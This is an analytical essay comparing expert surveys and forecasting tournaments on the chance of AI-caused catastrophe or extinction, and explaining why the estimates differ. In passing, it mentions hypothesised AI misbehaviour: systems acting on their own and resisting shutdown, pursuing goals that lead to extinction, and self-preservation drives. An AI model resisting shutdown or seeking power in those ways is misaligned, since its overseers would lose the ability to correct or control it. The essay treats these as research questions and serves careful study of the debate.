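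Respondents to the Cybernews poll answered both kinds of question. According to Alliancy, more than four in ten saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe this century, but only about two in ten chose misaligned AI as the greatest danger of the next ten years. So at least about half of those who gave 10 percent or more must have chosen some other danger. Some of them may expect people to cause the catastrophe by misusing AI, or expect it to happen more than ten years from now.

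Researchers' concerns in the UCL survey also varied with their expectations about AGI, which 51 percent agreed is inevitable and 24 percent did not. Only 5 percent of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment first, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. Hype was named first by 2 percent of those who agreed and 10 percent of those who disagreed.

Researchers in the UCL survey were also optimistic overall. 87 percent thought AI's benefits were at least as large as its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were larger. As in the ESPAI, researchers can be optimistic in this way and still see a real chance of disaster.

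### Who answered the UCL survey

The UCL team emailed its survey to 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had posted AI papers to a large online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. It sent two reminders and offered no payment. Of the people emailed, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, counting everyone who started the survey. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts in October 2025, gave 4 percent, which matches the share of invited people whose answers O'Donovan's team used. Both are well below the 15 percent response rate of Grace's own 2023 survey.

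Grace also objected that the team had chosen its population in a way outsiders couldn't check, had apparently thrown out a fifth of the completed surveys, and had not reported any attempt to measure or reduce non-response bias. The paper, published the following March, largely answers the first two objections by describing how the team built its list and explaining that the analysis covers only people who finished the survey and ticked a consent box. The third stands because O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply, but don't compare those who replied with those who didn't.

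That bias would have to be very large to overturn the main result. If researchers who worry most about existential risk were half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would still be below 7 percent. The two surveys cover different people, which matters more than the bias. The UCL sample includes social scientists who study AI and scientists who use it as a tool in other fields, whereas AI Impacts invites authors from six leading AI venues. The UCL answers also date from mid-2024, before AI agents could do much work on their own.

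### When a catastrophe can be financial

A study led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), produced much more alarming numbers. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's answers and reasons. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries.

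The specialists considered 24 risks, including discrimination, unemployment, cyberattacks and AI that pursues its own goals. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. In the "business as usual" scenario, in which companies and governments take no extra precautions, the average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was above 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. With affordable precautions, both fell to about 12 percent.

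"Catastrophic" had a much broader meaning here than in the ESPAI. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than 100 billion dollars, left several countries without power or destroyed privacy worldwide. Hurricane Katrina caused more than 100 billion dollars' worth of damage in 2005 but was not an existential catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at 10 billion dollars, but raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year.

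Ordinary harms can reach the catastrophic threshold of 100 billion dollars if they last, even without a single disaster. One specialist wrote that it would be hard to keep the damage from discriminatory AI under 20 billion dollars a year with affordable precautions. At that rate, the damage would reach 100 billion dollars in five years.

Suppose a specialist thinks AI-assisted cyberattacks have a 15 percent chance of costing more than 100 billion dollars by 2030, and a 0.1 percent chance of leading to human extinction. She has to put at least 15 points on "catastrophic". Because extinction would also count as catastrophic, her answer sets an upper limit on her probability of extinction from cyberattacks in those five years, but her actual probability is 150 times lower.

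Saeri and colleagues point out that earlier forecasting tournaments used stricter thresholds, such as 800 million deaths, and produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for 2030. They call their own definition more lenient. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* calls their threshold "deliberately high", which is also true compared with problems such as chatbots making things up. Readers who know only the word "catastrophic" can't tell which comparison applies.

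### Eighteen risks above 10 percent

The researchers warn against combining the figures for different risks because the risks in the study overlap heavily, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). A terrorist who builds a biological weapon with the help of AI, for example, could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 dangers each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent if the dangers were independent, but only 10 percent if a single event would set off all 18.

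The choice of experts probably raised the estimates, since people who study AI's risks tend to be worried about them. Participants needed at least two years' experience in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to the field, and some volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people whose invitations the organisers could track, 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. Each expert rated only the risks they knew well, so 163 people judged the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 judged environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about their own subject.

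When all the specialists picked the three risks that concerned them most from the full list, no single risk dominated. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8 percent picked. Random picks would have given every risk 12.5 percent. Overreliance on AI was the eighth most common choice, although the specialists who rated its severity ranked it twentieth. As in the UCL survey, what people worry about is a poor guide to how much harm they expect, though here different people answered the two questions.

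Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group, called the results "incredibly worrisome". A 10 percent chance of a million deaths or a financial crisis would be alarming, but the results are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

### What the AAAI survey asked

The AAAI, whose 2009 panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, convened another presidential panel under Francesca Rossi. For this project, 24 researchers examined 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people were surveyed. According to The Decoder, about two thirds of the respondents worked in universities and just over half lived in North America.

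Seventy-six percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches", which means using more computing power and data, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In a question about priorities, 77 percent preferred to design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 percent preferred to pursue AGI directly.

Neither question measures how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. A researcher who doubts that scaling will be enough may expect someone to find a better method in ten years, and may fear that method more. The second question is even harder to interpret because "acceptable" risk can refer to biased hiring software or to extinction, so people with different fears could give the same answer.

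TechSpot reported "growing skepticism" about scaling based on a single survey, which can't show a trend. In a later Cybernews poll, 52 percent said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 22 percent thought that AGI already existed. This poll doesn't establish a trend either, because the questions and respondents were different. The drop from 76 to 52 percent may have little to do with the progress AI made in between.

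### One small poll, several headlines

Cybernews polled its 103 researchers a few weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation had put extinction in the news. Asked for the greatest danger of the next ten years, 37.9 percent picked misuse by people, 28.2 percent picked structural effects such as concentrated power, and 20.4 percent picked misaligned AI, according to Playtech. A far larger share picked misalignment than had mentioned existential risk or alignment to the UCL team. Two years of news may explain some of the difference, but the format may too, because Cybernews offered misalignment as one of a few options while the UCL respondents had to think of it themselves.

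These percentages stand for 39, 29 and 21 people. If Cybernews had drawn its sample at random, the true share for misuse could be from about 29 to 47 percent. Chance could easily explain misuse's ten-person lead over structural effects, but probably not its 18-person lead over misalignment.

That calculation covers only random sampling error. Playtech's account doesn't include the number of people Cybernews invited, and a news site that recruits researchers online may attract those with strong opinions. If so, a larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same bias. A few extreme answers can also shift the mean of a small sample. In the Swedish newspaper poll that Omni reported, the three mathematics professors with estimates of 60 to 80 percent made up 6 percent of the sample and would have added about four points to its mean by themselves.

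The poll also asked how fast companies should develop the most advanced systems. About 39 percent wanted to slow down and 16 percent wanted a temporary halt. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, which appears to report this poll, Sandle (2026) wrote that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. That is correct for the people who answered, but given the margin of error, the share among researchers in general could be anywhere from about 45 to 65 percent. Sandle also wrote that unease was "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". The poll could show such a change only if Cybernews had asked the same question before.

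Alliancy's introduction also leaves out a condition. It states that nearly two thirds of the researchers found it plausible that AI would become a major threat to humanity within five years. In Playtech's fuller account, they were judging an AI system that can improve itself, and only about a quarter of them thought such a system already existed. Calling the threat plausible also doesn't show how probable they thought it was.

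Playtech's headline was about the 40 percent of surveyed researchers who wanted a slowdown, Alliancy's was about the fear of human misuse, and Sandle's was about self-improving systems. None of the headlines mentioned that 48.5 percent of those surveyed expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29 percent expected it to be bad.

### What each result can support

| Survey | Question | Sample | Response rate | What the result can support |
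|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCL, 2024 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3,718 answers from authors of AI papers | 7.6% started, and the team analysed 4.3% | Few researchers name existential risk first, but they may still think it fairly likely |
| MIT-led Delphi study, 2025 | How likely is each of 24 risks to cause each level of harm by 2030? | 272 specialists in AI risk, with 34 to 163 rating each risk | 20% of the invitations the organisers could track | Specialists see a substantial chance of very large harm, most of which could fall far short of extinction |
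| AAAI, 2024–25 | Will scaling produce AGI, and should acceptable risk come before pursuing it? | 475 people, mostly academics | Not known | Most respondents doubted one route to AGI and preferred caution, whatever risk they had in mind |
| Cybernews, 2026 | What is the greatest danger of the next ten years, and how fast should AI develop? | 103 authors of AI papers or preprints | Not known | These 103 people disagreed widely, and more of them feared misuse than misalignment |

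## Why groups of experts disagree

Much of the difference between these surveys' results comes from differences in their questions, but groups of experts also disagree widely when they answer the same question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons and disease had several months to change one another's minds about threats to humanity. Rose Hadshar and the institute describe four stages in which participants made forecasts, explained them and argued about them.

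The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster at 1 percent, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The table gives the medians for AI alone. In it, "catastrophe" means the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
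|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrinks over longer time horizons when measured as a ratio, but grows when measured in percentage points. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', compared with 8 times by 2100, while the difference between the two medians rises from 0.02 percentage points to 2.6.

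Individuals in the same group differed far more than the group medians did, so a person's group is a poor predictor of their estimate. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the AI experts' answers fell between one in a thousand and near certainty.

Four months of discussion changed few minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will soon show them to be wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. However, someone who sincerely expects dangerous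 AI to arrive in the 2040s should also make extreme forecasts for 2100 but not for 2025.

### Paying people to guess what others will say

Forecasters who correctly predict extinction won't be around to collect a prize, so most of the money in the tournament described in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* was for persuasive arguments, forecasts of smaller events on the way to a disaster, and correct guesses about other participants' answers. Paying for such guesses is called reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions whose answers nobody can check in time. An organiser divides skilled forecasters into two separate groups and pays each person more the closer their answer is to the other group's median.

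In their example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. If all three say zero, they win, so they don't need to do the work. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they have to do it too to match her.

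Offering experts prizes for predicting each other's answers assumes that everyone who works hard will arrive at the same number, but experts on AI risk arrive at very different ones even when they work hard. If Anna's analysis gives 20 percent and Bob's gives 0.1 percent, Bob's best chance of winning a prize is to predict Anna's answer, even if he thinks it is wrong.

The mathematical model in *Reciprocal Scoring* can show how strong this temptation is. Suppose a forecaster's own best estimate is *T* and she expects the others to average *G*. She cares about the truth with weight *α* and about the prize with weight *π*. Her best answer is then

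(*αT* + *πG*) / (*α* + *π*).

If a forecaster believes the risk is 10 percent, expects the others to average 2 percent, and cares equally about truth and money, she should say 6 percent. If she cares three times as much about the money, she should say 4 percent. Karger and Monrad's model avoids this problem by assuming that forecasters know nothing about one another except that they are all unbiased. Each then expects the others' average to match her own belief, so she reports that belief honestly. This assumption doesn't fit people who have argued for months, because they know how the others' views differ from their own.

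Reciprocal scoring has done well where people could look up good information. In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten things that would be known by the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win money only by lottery. On the main measure, the two competing groups were equally accurate, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group that competed on accuracy did slightly better. The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder, but not that their answers are right when even the best forecasters have no way of finding out.

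Participants' guesses about other people's answers are still evidence of what they thought of one another. In the 2022 tournament, strong believers in AI risk overestimated others' long-range forecasts. Pluralistic ignorance, in which worried people wrongly think few others share their concern, would have led them to underestimate those forecasts.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who thought an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was very unlikely and 11 who thought it was a serious possibility. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts in the subject, and the institute found them through the effective altruism community and staff at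 Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, writing and talking to the other side, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, but not necessarily because of the sceptics. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain why the groups still disagreed, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

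The institute asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by about 2030 and would change their estimates the most. The crux that would bring the sides closest together was whether the evaluation group now called METR would find that AI systems could operate on their own and resist being shut down outside a controlled environment. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

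One reason may be that the two sides disagreed about several things at once. The institute identified four: how soon AI will far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for them, and how well society would respond. Suppose a catastrophe requires the worse answer to all four. Someone who gives each worse answer a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have come true, should put the risk at 24 percent, while someone who gives each 18 percent should put it at 0.1 percent. These figures are invented, but they nearly reproduce the two groups' starting medians. If the second person comes to accept 70 percent for one of the four, her estimate rises only to 0.4 percent, and if she accepts it for three, to 6 percent.

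The concerned side could object that this arithmetic covers only one route to catastrophe. Other routes would add to the total, and a forecaster who multiplies many small probabilities may leave out routes she hasn't thought of. The sceptics in the study mostly distrusted long theoretical arguments in general, while the concerned participants were more willing to rely on them.

The groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. The median sceptic put the chance at 30 percent and the median concerned participant at 40. "Severe harm" included extinction, the loss of half the population through misaligned AI, and average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. Since the question extended both the deadline and the list of outcomes, nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the rise in the sceptics' median from 0.12 percent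 to 30. A sceptic could expect AI to make people miserable centuries from now and still think extinction is very unlikely.

Some sceptics considered even a small risk serious. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1 percent or 25 percent.

### Whether sceptics know less about the arguments

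People who worry about AI often suspect that their critics haven't studied the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, who rated their knowledge of technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

Respondents who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. Respondents with the opposite view, that AI is an uncontrollable agent, tended to believe both that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

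Many people hold opinions from both clusters, though. Forty-three percent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120 percent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both statements. These respondents might think that the public debate exaggerates a real danger.

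One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the claim that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to seek resources and preserve itself. Field's abstract states that only 21 percent of respondents had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21 percent is the share who said they knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the other 16 percent presumably knew a little.

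People who knew more about AI safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the link was often weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was -0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers.

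Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. Cause and effect could also be reversed, because people who already fear a catastrophe have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than people who find the idea of one silly. The sample makes this harder to judge, because its safety researchers were likely both to know such terms and to be worried. There were no more than about ten of them, and most had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge. Field's reasoning would also let a sceptic blame concern on ignorance, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

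Field's survey also included an experiment that could separate cause from effect. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. None of the warnings had a clear effect on people's opinions. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Participants also spent less than five minutes reading, and a year of study might change opinions even if such a short text doesn't.

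Other evidence suggests that knowledge only partly explains the disagreement. At the Harvard lecture, people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates the most, so learning the arguments can make people more worried, at least when they hear them from an advocate. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration studied the same arguments for 80 hours and barely changed their estimates.

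Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared 38 of the 2022 forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and the more accurate experts weren't noticeably more or less worried about the long term than the other experts. If one side understood AI better, it should also have made better short-term forecasts, so their record so far gives no reason to prefer either. This doesn't prove that both sides are equally good at predicting extinction.

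### Who joins the field

Groups can also differ because of who joins them. Suppose 1,000 machine learning students attend the same lecture on AI risk, and afterwards 100 put the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and 900 put it at 1 percent. If 30 of the worried students and 9 of the others go into AI safety, the median safety researcher among them will put the risk at 25 percent, even if none of them learns anything more about it.

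A survey from February 2026 found high estimates among people who work on these risks. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent, with individual estimates ranging from 5 to 95 percent. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also include the risk from nuclear war or engineered diseases. The organisers also warned that most people who attend such a meeting have already concluded that the risks deserve their attention.

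The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, regularly surveys a wider range of people: computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Greek news site Insider.gr, relaying a Bloomberg article, gives the medians without either condition.

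| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 was 2.13 percent, almost the same as in 2026. The experts' median was 12 percent in 2022 and 5 percent in 2026. The drop is probably due to the tournament and the panel recruiting different experts, since experts are unlikely to have become less worried as AI became far more capable. If so, much of the 2022 gap between experts and superforecasters existed because the AI experts who signed up were unusually worried.

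Selection affects superforecasters as well. The world usually changes little over the period that most tournament questions cover, so tournaments may have favoured people who expect little change. That expectation would mislead them if AI caused a sudden, large change. Neither selection effect shows which group is wrong. People who study volcanoes, for example, were probably interested in them before they knew much about them, but they still know more about eruptions than others do.

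Risk estimates also depend on the expected speed of AI progress. For 2100, the same experts' estimates were five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, a larger ratio than the one between experts' and superforecasters' estimates. In written comments, both optimists and pessimists said that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

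### A forecast of a vote

An earlier question to the same panel led to a dispute over what the answers meant. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) at first reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI would write prize-winning novels and do years of research in days or weeks.

The institute had instead asked the panellists to predict what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. One expert might be certain that 23 percent of her colleagues would choose it and the rest would choose something milder. Another might see a 23 percent chance that all of them would choose it and a 77 percent chance that none would. Both should answer 23, although the first expects only a minority to choose the rapid scenario and the second thinks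 everyone might. Their answer is a predicted share of votes, which can differ from the probability of winning. For example, a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of winning.

The second problem was that a scenario can be the closest of three to what happens without coming true. Readers pointed out both mistakes, and the institute corrected its wording to describe what panellists expected other panellists to say.

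Asking forecasters to predict a future verdict produces forecasts that someone can eventually score, which is hard to do for a vague event such as "rapid progress". The panel still uses this method. One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* depends on whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists, as the institute now states. Vagueness is less of a problem for the catastrophe forecasts, because people could count the deaths of a tenth of humanity, though they might still argue about whether AI had caused them.

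### Different starting points

Two people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree if they began with different probabilities, which statisticians call priors. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which made rapid human extinction seem unlikely. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived. On most continents, many of the large mammals died out.

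Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a worried expert puts it at 25 percent. Both then see an experimental result that they consider five times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. By the rules of probability, the sceptic should move to 0.5 percent and the worried expert to about 62 percent. Each has reacted correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 62. To reach 25 percent, the sceptic would need evidence more than 300 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, which a few months of discussion or a single test result in 2030 will rarely provide.

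Small changes of mind therefore don't prove that the experts were stubborn. Different priors would explain why the groups could describe each other's arguments accurately and still disagree widely, and why no single crux did much to bring their views together. But this doesn't explain where the priors came from. An expert may have chosen a comparison with extinct mammals because it is the best one available, or because the people around her use it. Nobody has a tested method for deciding whether the arrival of superhuman AI is more like the arrival of humans or more like an ordinary century of technological change.

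### What counts as a catastrophe

Some of the apparent disagreement disappears once the definitions are side by side.

| Study | What had to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Through AI, humanity dies out or suffers an economic or population collapse lasting at least a million years, by 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%, concerned participants 20% |
| Summit survey, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
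| Expert panel, 2026 | AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Superforecasters 2.4%, experts 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | An event driven by AI kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars' worth of damage by 2050 | Superforecasters 70%, experts 62% |

In the last row, the superforecasters are the more pessimistic group. They evidently take the risks of AI seriously in general but doubt that the harm will grow from dozens of deaths to hundreds of millions. The Delphi study of 24 risks used yet another threshold, and the University of Queensland (2026) mentions a global collapse of democracy and civil rights as one way of reaching it.

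Inconsistent treatment of disempowerment adds to the confusion. The summit survey could have counted a future in which machines run the world and look after people well, but the adversarial collaboration would not have. One summit attendee put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be bad in itself. Another didn't consider humans disempowered if their preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence on the future.

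Like the five experts who wrote for The Conversation, the panellists disagreed about when to count AI as the cause of a catastrophe. Some argued that AI is becoming so entangled with everything that it will play a part in almost any disaster. Others regarded a nuclear war or a pandemic as separate from AI risk. The median panellist attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30 percent if it is slow.

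The format of the answer also affects estimates. Members of the public gave far lower estimates when they answered in the form "1 in X". But these differences cannot explain the gap between experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, because both groups answered the same questions, with the same definitions, in the same format. At most, the two groups interpreted the wording differently, and they had months to notice that they had.

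### When 241 answers are worth two

Agreement, like disagreement, can be hard to interpret. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general version of the ESPAI question (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

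Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which narrows the range a little, but the models' estimates were still far closer together than people's are. Newer models' estimates were also closer together than those of older models, but no higher. This agreement more likely comes from developers training their models on much of the same text, including news reports about surveys of experts, than from the models being well-informed judges. Eighteen percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

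Statisticians can estimate how much such agreement is worth. If *n* sources are equally reliable and the correlation between any two sources' errors is *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models would be worth about two independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, they would be worth about ten. Nobody knows the true correlation, and the narrow range can't reveal it, because models that all make the same mistake agree just as closely as models that are all right.

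Some of the results don't look like simple copying. The typical model's estimate rose from 7 percent among the cheapest models to about 13 percent among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Kauk considers whether capable systems might have some information about their own abilities, but concludes that the data don't show this. The systems may only have absorbed more of what worried people have written.

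Human experts share sources too. The tournament's organisers showed participants earlier estimates of the risk, and people at the same safety conference have often read the same essays. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is mostly because people would assume that colleagues they trust had learned something new. That assumption is sensible for each person, but if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds, or follows the few who do, the group's median reflects fewer independent judgements than the group has members.

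Researchers could measure the effect directly in language models. Kauk proposes checking whether a model's estimates stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of its training data.
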